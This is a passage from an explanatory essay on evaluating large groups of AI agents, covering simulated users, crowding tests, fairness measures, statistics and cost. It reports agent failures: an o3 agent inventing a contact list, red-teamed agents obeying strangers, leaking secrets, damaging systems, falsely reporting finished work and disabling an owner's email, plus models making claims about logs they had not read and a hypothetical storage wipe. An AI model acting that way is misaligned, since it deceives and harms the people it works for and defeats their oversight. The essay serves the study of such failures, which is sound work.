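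After every 40 actions, an agent chooses what to add to its memory file, and it shortens the file when it gets too long. Some information disappears, so agents repeat work. An agent may also keep a conclusion but drop the doubts that went with it. For example, it may read in its notes that it has checked a document and have no way of knowing that the check was incomplete. Other agents can then build on the mistake. The agents also write onboarding guides and lists of lessons that they seldom consult.

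*Why we need a machine sociology #4* quotes AI Digest's account of an agent running on o3 that invented a list of 93 contacts for an event. The other agents accepted that the list existed, and the group wasted more than eight hours. Sharing information helped in a gaming contest, where agents copied others who reported doing well and scored higher than they would have alone. When AI Digest repeated the contest without the group chat, the agents stayed with the first game they tried.

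The gaming result is more informative than the story about the contact list because the gaming run was repeated without sharing. An agent working alone could also have invented the list and lost just as much time. The growth from 4 to 27 agents can't show the effect of crowding either, since the running time and the goals also changed.

*Agents of Chaos* was shorter and more hostile. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents email, chat, lasting memory and nearly unrestricted control of their own virtual machines. Twenty researchers then spent two weeks trying to make them fail. The eleven case studies include agents that obeyed people other than their owners, disclosed sensitive information, damaged their own systems or reported finishing work they hadn't done. In one case, an agent disabled its owner's email program to protect a secret that someone else had asked it to keep.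 Some attacks failed because the agents refused to cooperate.

One such case proves that a failure is possible, which was the study's purpose. The study doesn't show how common such failures are, because the researchers could have found their eleven cases in fifty attempts or in five thousand. The software they used isn't meant for several users, and they didn't follow its safety advice. Shapira and colleagues also note that people initiated most of the agents' actions. The results are therefore better evidence about poorly secured agents under attack than about agents that coordinate on their own.

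Observers can also miss rare failures. If a failure occurs in 1 of every 1,000 conversations, there is a 74% chance that it won't appear in 300.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) combined a real setting with a controlled comparison. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy or sell. Agents then spent a week bargaining on their behalf without asking for approval, and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. One agent bought a snowboard identical to one its user already owned. The employees exchanged the actual goods.

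Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, but only one determined who got what. In two versions, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each employee had a 50% chance of getting an agent that ran on the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus agents completed about two more deals per person than Haiku agents, and the same item sold for $3.64 more on average when an Opus agent was selling it. Employees rated the deals equally fair with both models. In the mixed markets, 28 employees had an Opus agent in one and a Haiku agent in the other. Of these, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance.

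Because Anthropic assigned the models at random, the difference in results is good evidence that the model mattered. But the sellers' gains came from the buyers, so giving everyone Opus wouldn't earn every seller an extra $3.64. The participants were colleagues who had volunteered, and had little reason to cheat each other. The software had agents act one at a time in random order, so two buyers could never claim the same item at the same moment.

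### When to trust a simulated crowd

The members of a simulated crowd should behave like the individuals they represent, and the group should have realistic statistics, including how much its members vary. Both should also change as they would in reality when something in the environment changes. This last criterion matters most for testing, because adding a new agent changes the environment.

A simulated user can look human and still be a poor stand-in for a real one. In *SWE-Together* (2026), four annotators compared records of real and simulated users of coding agents, and mistook the simulated user for the real one 46% of the time, which is close to chance. The simulated user follows a script that sets out a real user's messages and when to send each one. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) found that when a new agent departed from the recorded session, this simulated user often had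 nothing suitable to say. In 96.1% of replays, the simulated user at least once did no more than accept the agent's work or tell it to continue.

Kim, Wu and Kim tested whether simulated users respond like real ones, using 89 recorded sessions in which a user had objected to something the agent did. They told one new agent to repeat those actions and another to avoid them. The second agent should do better with a realistic simulated user. It won 66.3% of comparisons when the simulated user was based on the original person's aims and reasons for objecting. With the scripted user it won 55.6%, which isn't reliably better than the 50% expected by chance. In about half of the replays, even the better simulated user asked for extra work that the real person had never requested.

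A simulated crowd can fail the same kind of test. In the human cooperation experiment, some players kept the same neighbours, while others got new ones every round. The table shows how often people and Llama 4 agents cooperated.

| Network | People, same neighbours | People, new neighbours | Agents, same neighbours | Agents, new neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar numbers of neighbours | 36.8% | 29.2% | 29.1% | 23.8% |
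| Very different numbers of neighbours | 40.5% | 32.2% | 31.4% | 36.1% |

Changing neighbours made people less cooperative in both networks. It also made the simulated agents less cooperative in the first network, but it made them more cooperative in the second. The simulated figures may come from single runs, so the reversal could be partly due to chance. Still, a planner who relied on this simulation could have chosen the wrong policy for the second network, even though the simulated averages were within about 10 points of the human ones.

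Checks on simulated users can miss faults. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) introduced ten faults into simulated users, such as giving the user the wrong goal or making it approve broken work. Each of four existing sets of checks caught at most six. None caught a simulated user that favoured one agent, although this changed how the agents ranked. The researchers' own checks caught all ten, but they designed the faults and the checks together, so the checks might miss other faults. Of the six simulated users they compared, the one that behaved most like real people did not rank agents most accurately.

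A tester who only wants to rank agents can therefore accept some unrealistic behaviour, as long as it affects every agent equally. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulated users for the broad comparison, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds.

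## How to design a test that varies crowding

After choosing who will play the other parties, a tester needs to make the environment more crowded without making the task harder. Suppose a company wants to know how many of its coding agents can share a *build server*, a set of machines that compile code and run its tests. Each agent has 150 minutes to fix one bug. The bugs are in separate projects, so the agents' code can't conflict and they share only the server. A build takes one machine 10 minutes, and each fix needs three builds: one to reproduce the bug, one to try a fix and one to confirm the final version.

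### Changing one thing at a time

Each fix uses 30 minutes of machine time and each machine supplies 150, so one machine can support at most five fixes. The tester could use these conditions:

| Agents | Machines | Build minutes needed | Build minutes available | Load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 120 | 150 | 80% |
| 8 | 2 | 240 | 300 | 80% |
| 16 | 4 | 480 | 600 | 80% |
| 32 | 8 | 960 | 1,200 | 80% |
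| 16 | 8 | 480 | 1,200 | 40% |
| 16 | 3 | 480 | 450 | 107% |
| 16 | 2 | 480 | 300 | 160% |

The top four rows vary the number of agents while each agent's share of the server stays the same. The four rows with 16 agents vary the load, with contention in the last two.

Adding agents while keeping one machine would make the test simpler but the results impossible to interpret. With 16 agents on one machine, at most five can finish, so the highest possible success rate falls from 100% to 31% even if the agents coordinate perfectly. A tester who saw only the scores could easily blame the drop on the agents.

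Using different bugs at each group size causes a similar problem, because the larger groups may have harder bugs. The token-budget scenarios of Paliskara and colleagues have this problem. The tester can avoid it by drawing every group at random from the same pool of bugs and reusing the same groups of 16 at every load.

Wu and colleagues separated two explanations this way when they tested whether a model reads all its teammates' logs before making claims about them. At first, each extra teammate brought another branch of code to review, so the team and the workload grew together. They then varied team size and workload independently for Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1. The table shows how often the models missed a deletion but still made a claim about every log.

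| | 4 branches to review | 16 branches to review |
|---|---|---|
| 4 teammates | 0 of 17 runs | 27 of 56 |
| 16 teammates | 0 of 16 runs | 41 of 56 |

The number of branches clearly matters. Extra teammates may matter too, since failures rose from 48% to 73% when they were added to a test with 16 branches. But the models failed in 16 of 24 runs with 16 active teammates and in 14 of 24 when 12 of those teammates were away, a difference that could easily be chance.

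Even at a constant load, waiting times depend on the number of machines. On a real server, builds vary in length and arrive at random times, so waits are shorter with several machines sharing one queue than with one machine. In the simple queueing model used earlier, a ten-minute build at 80% load takes an average of 50 minutes from submission to result with one machine, but only about 17 minutes with four. To measure this effect, the tester can replace the agents with a program that submits builds by a fixed rule and see how its results change with size.

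As a group grows, information can also reach a smaller share of its members. In *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies*, Wu and Xiao (2026) simulated a system in which the victim of a selfish act told four randomly chosen agents. As the population grew a hundredfold, the share of decisions for which an agent had relevant gossip fell from 75% to 1.3%. With a public record, the share stayed near 93%. On the build server, a warning sent to four colleagues reaches everyone else in a group of five but only about a quarter of the others in a group of 16. The tester should therefore decide whether messages go to a fixed number of agents or to every agent, and report the choice.

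Wu and Xiao identify two further ways to misread the effect of size. If every group already succeeds almost all the time, a helpful rule will seem useless at every size. If larger groups need longer to settle, a fixed time limit will make them appear to fail. Wu and Xiao also found that one model's rate of giving in a simple sharing game rose from about 60% to 93% within days, although the model's name hadn't changed. A tester who runs all the small groups one week and the large groups the next could mistake this kind of change for an effect of crowding, so it is safer to run the conditions in random order.

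### What each control shows

Four arrangements of agents answer different questions:

| Arrangement | What it shows |
|---|---|
| One agent with one bug and a free machine | Whether the model can fix the bug, and how many builds it uses |
| A coordinator with all 16 bugs | How well one agent manages the shared server when it knows every request |
| A silent team of 16 | What separate agents achieve when they can see the queue but can't discuss it |
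| A peer-to-peer team of 16 | What the same agents achieve when they can also send messages |

The tester can express the gap between the coordinator and the peer-to-peer team as a relative coordination loss. Comparing the silent and peer-to-peer teams shows whether messages help.

To avoid the uneven comparisons described earlier, the tester should give the coordinator and the team the same instructions. The coordinator also shouldn't lose just because it has 16 times as much code to write. Paliskara and colleagues prevent this in their token-budget scenarios with a simulated clock that doesn't advance while an agent thinks or writes. But such a clock can hide race conditions, which depend on how long agents really take.

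### Placing an agent among strangers

Agents that work well with copies of themselves may do badly with other agents. *Melting Pot*, a set of games from DeepMind, tests this for agents that learn by trial and error. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) describes the two parts of each test scenario. The *substrate* is the physical world and its rules, such as a map with apples that grow back unless players pick too many. The *background population* is the other players, which the researchers trained separately. The agents under test, called the *focal population*, can practise in the substrate as much as their developers like, but they never meet the background players before the test.

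There are three kinds of scenario:

- In *resident mode*, the tested agents are the majority. This shows whether their way of cooperating survives a few unfamiliar players.
- In *visitor mode*, the tested agents are the minority. This can show whether they recognise and follow other players' customs.
- In *universalisation mode*, every player is a copy of one tested agent, which shows what would happen if everyone behaved like that.

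The researchers compare this to the situation of a driverless car company that doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority or most of the traffic. On the build server, the tester could put 12 of the company's agents with 4 from other developers, then reverse the numbers. If the other agents always cancel builds they no longer need, the tester could use visitor mode to see whether the company's agents learn to do the same.

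The main score is the average reward of the tested agents, excluding the background players. Leibo and colleagues also suggest measuring the background players' rewards and how evenly they are distributed, since a tested agent can score well by harming others. In their experiments, agents trained to maximise the whole group's reward often did worse with unfamiliar players than agents trained to maximise their own.

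*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) lets players have different roles and includes more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios. In the build-server test, one agent could be the release manager, with permission to reorder the queue.

A later contest based on Melting Pot showed that unfamiliar partners don't guarantee a good test of cooperation. Entries from 23 teams faced 51 unseen scenarios, but the winner used fixed rules written for particular substrates. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that the top entries were more likely to score well where cooperation wasn't needed. A tester should therefore report results separately for scenarios in which cooperation helps.

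The Concordia contest applied the same approach to language models in 2024. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes five settings, including price haggling and a labour dispute. The 25 teams wrote scaffolds for the same small model, Gemma 2 9B, so no team could win by using a better model. The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1. Several participants reported much higher scores in the practice scenarios than in the hidden ones, which suggests that they had fitted their agents too closely to the practice scenarios.

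Two papers from 2026 separate kinds of unfamiliarity that earlier tests often combined. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* tests new partners separately from new kitchen layouts in a cooking game. *NestRL* varies whether the partners adapt to the tested agent. An agent using GPT-6.1 succeeded every time with partners that didn't adapt, and 89% of the time with adaptive partners that could all prepare every recipe. When adaptive partners had different skills, its success rate dropped to 33%. Background agents that follow fixed scripts could therefore make the tested agent look much better at teamwork than it is.

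### Four measures

The *group outcome* should be measured as a share of the best feasible result. With 16 agents and two machines, only ten fixes are possible. A team that completes six has a raw success rate of 37.5% but has made 60% of the possible fixes. The tester can also give more important bugs a higher value, as in the token-budget scenarios.

The *share of agents that act* is the proportion that submit at least one build. A low share can mean that agents are waiting for someone else to take charge, but it isn't always bad. When only ten fixes are possible, six agents should stand aside. The tester should check whether they agreed to do so.

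*Jain's fairness index*, which three computer scientists proposed in 1984, measures how evenly n parties share something. If party i receives xᵢ, the index is

(x₁ + … + xₙ)² / (n(x₁² + … + xₙ²)).

If four agents get three builds each, Jain's fairness index is 12² / (4 × 36) = 1. If they get 6, 3, 3 and 0, it is 12² / (4 × 54), or about 0.67. If one agent gets all 12, it is 0.25, the lowest possible value for four agents.

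An even division can be useless, however. Two machines can run 30 builds in 150 minutes, and every fix needs three builds. If 14 of the 16 agents get two builds each and the other two get one each, the index is 0.97, but nobody finishes. The best plan gives three builds to each of ten agents and none to the other six, for an index of 0.625. Paliskara and colleagues therefore show the optimal plan's index next to the teams' results. The index is also the same whether everyone gets an equally large amount or an equally small one, and it is undefined if nobody gets anything.

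Averages can hide rare severe outcomes, so the tester should count these separately. For example, an agent might destroy everyone's work by wiping the server's storage to free up space. If this never happens in 20 episodes, the true rate could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take 299 episodes with no cases.

What the tester counts also matters. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) discusses Anthropic's report that 4 of 328 test prompts led Claude 2 to give a response worse than a standard refusal. That count doesn't show how often a user would receive such a response, because the same prompt can produce a harmful answer on one attempt and a safe one on the next. For the build server, the tester should report both the number of episodes with a wipe and the total number of wipes.

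### Why 320 results can be worth 38

Agents in the same episode are not independent. If one agent floods the queue, many of the others may fail as well. The tester can correct for this in the same way as for solitary trials that share a machine. With 16 agents per episode and a correlation of 0.5 between their results, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (16 − 1) × 0.5 = 8.5.

Twenty episodes produce 320 individual results, but these carry only as much information as about 38 independent results (320 / 8.5). If half the agents succeed, the margin of error is about 16 percentage points in either direction. A tester who treated all 320 results as independent would calculate a margin of 5.5 points, and could mistake chance variation for a real difference between two team sizes.

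Adding agents to each episode adds little information. Running 32 agents in each of 20 episodes gives 640 results, equivalent to about 39 independent results. Running 16 agents in each of 40 episodes also gives 640 results, but these are equivalent to about 75 independent ones.

The correlation of 0.5 is only an example, and the real figure can be very different. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention, had 20 results per prompt with a correlation of 0.258, so its 2,400 results gave about as much information as 407 independent ones. In a crowded test the correlation can even be negative, because one agent's success may cause another's failure. If exactly ten of 16 agents succeed in every episode, the group's success rate doesn't vary, and the usual formula for independent results would overstate the uncertainty.

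The simplest solution is to calculate one number per episode, such as the share of the optimum, and compare these numbers. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends this for computer experiments in general. A tester who needs results for individual agents can use *clustered standard errors*, which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains for language model tests. These standard errors allow for correlation within each group without assuming how strong it is.

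More episodes of one scenario make its result more precise, but the tester needs more scenarios to find out whether the result holds beyond that one.

Lost episodes can also bias the comparison. If each agent has a 2% chance of failing because of a provider error, about 8% of episodes with four agents will have at least one failure, compared with 28% of episodes with 16. The tester should rerun these episodes under a rule chosen in advance, and check whether failures are more common when the agents use the service heavily.

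### Cost and cheaper designs

Running MAMUBench's 74 scenarios once with a peer-to-peer team of Claude Opus 5 agents uses about 3.4 billion tokens, or 46 million per scenario. Paliskara and colleagues estimate that running every arrangement once uses 5.4 billion tokens and takes about 370 hours if the episodes run one after another. Twenty repetitions would use 108 billion tokens, even if the episodes ran in parallel to save time.

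If an episode on the build server used 46 million tokens, 20 episodes of each of the seven conditions would use about 6.4 billion. At an average price of $1 per million tokens, this would cost $6,400 for the peer-to-peer teams alone. Several changes could reduce the cost, but each loses something:

- *Fewer sizes.* The tester could start with 4 and 32 agents and add the sizes between them only if the results differ. This could miss a peak in the middle, such as the one in the exam discussions described earlier.
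- *Cheap models in the other seats.* The tester pays for only one expensive agent per episode, but can't see how several strong agents affect each other.
- *Scripted partners.* These cost very little to run, but can't adapt when the agent does something unexpected.
- *Strategies written as code.* The programs of Willis and colleagues can play in groups of 256 without further calls to a language model, but they can't negotiate or rethink their approach.
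- *Single decisions.* The tester shows an agent one situation, such as a long queue with a warning from a colleague, and records what it does. The tester then calculates how often that situation would arise in a larger group.

The last method, from Wu and Xiao, estimates the effect of each source of information by multiplying how often it reaches a decision by how much it changes that decision, then adds up the results. For example, a warning that reaches 25% of decisions and makes an agent 40 percentage points more likely to wait should raise the overall rate of waiting by 10 points. In a small test of gossip among language models, these sums matched the group's behaviour with both 8 and 64 agents, except near the final round. With 64 agents, the gossip never reached a relevant decision in 945 opportunities, so it had no effect.

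The method fails if the tester overlooks a source of information or if two sources change each other's effect. Wording also matters, because agents responded to the number of complaints about a partner but showed no clear response to population size unless the message also gave the complaints as a percentage. A few full runs at large sizes are therefore still needed to check the predictions.

### Whether crowded tests can become standard

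The benchmark by Wu and colleagues is good evidence that crowded tests with small teams are reliable and affordable enough for developers to run on every new model. Only 79% of its individual tests gave the same verdict in all three attempts, but averaging over many tasks removed most of the noise. Models' overall scores had a correlation of at least 0.98 between sets of attempts. Testing a model cost between $1.80 and $662, not counting the partners and judges, and the strong model GPT-6.1 Sol cost only $30. One developer, humans&, already reports the benchmark in the model card for its Ampersand model, and the UK AI Security Institute has added it to its public collection of evaluations.

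These low costs depend on using scripted partners and teams of two to five. Because of the expense, the researchers tested larger teams only on safety and misconduct. Paliskara and colleagues also say most researchers can't yet afford experiments like theirs. A reasonable compromise would be to test each new model with 4 and 16 agents at the same load, and repeat the full set of sizes and loads less often. At 46 million tokens per episode, 20 episodes of each size would take about 1.8 billion tokens.

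The objection is much stronger for rare disasters. Running the 299 episodes needed to show that a server wipe happens less than 1% of the time would take nearly 14 billion tokens for one model in one condition. Testers can use fewer tokens by creating the circumstances in which a wipe is most likely, such as a full disk shortly before a deadline. They would learn how agents behave in that situation, but would still need deployment records to know how often it arises.
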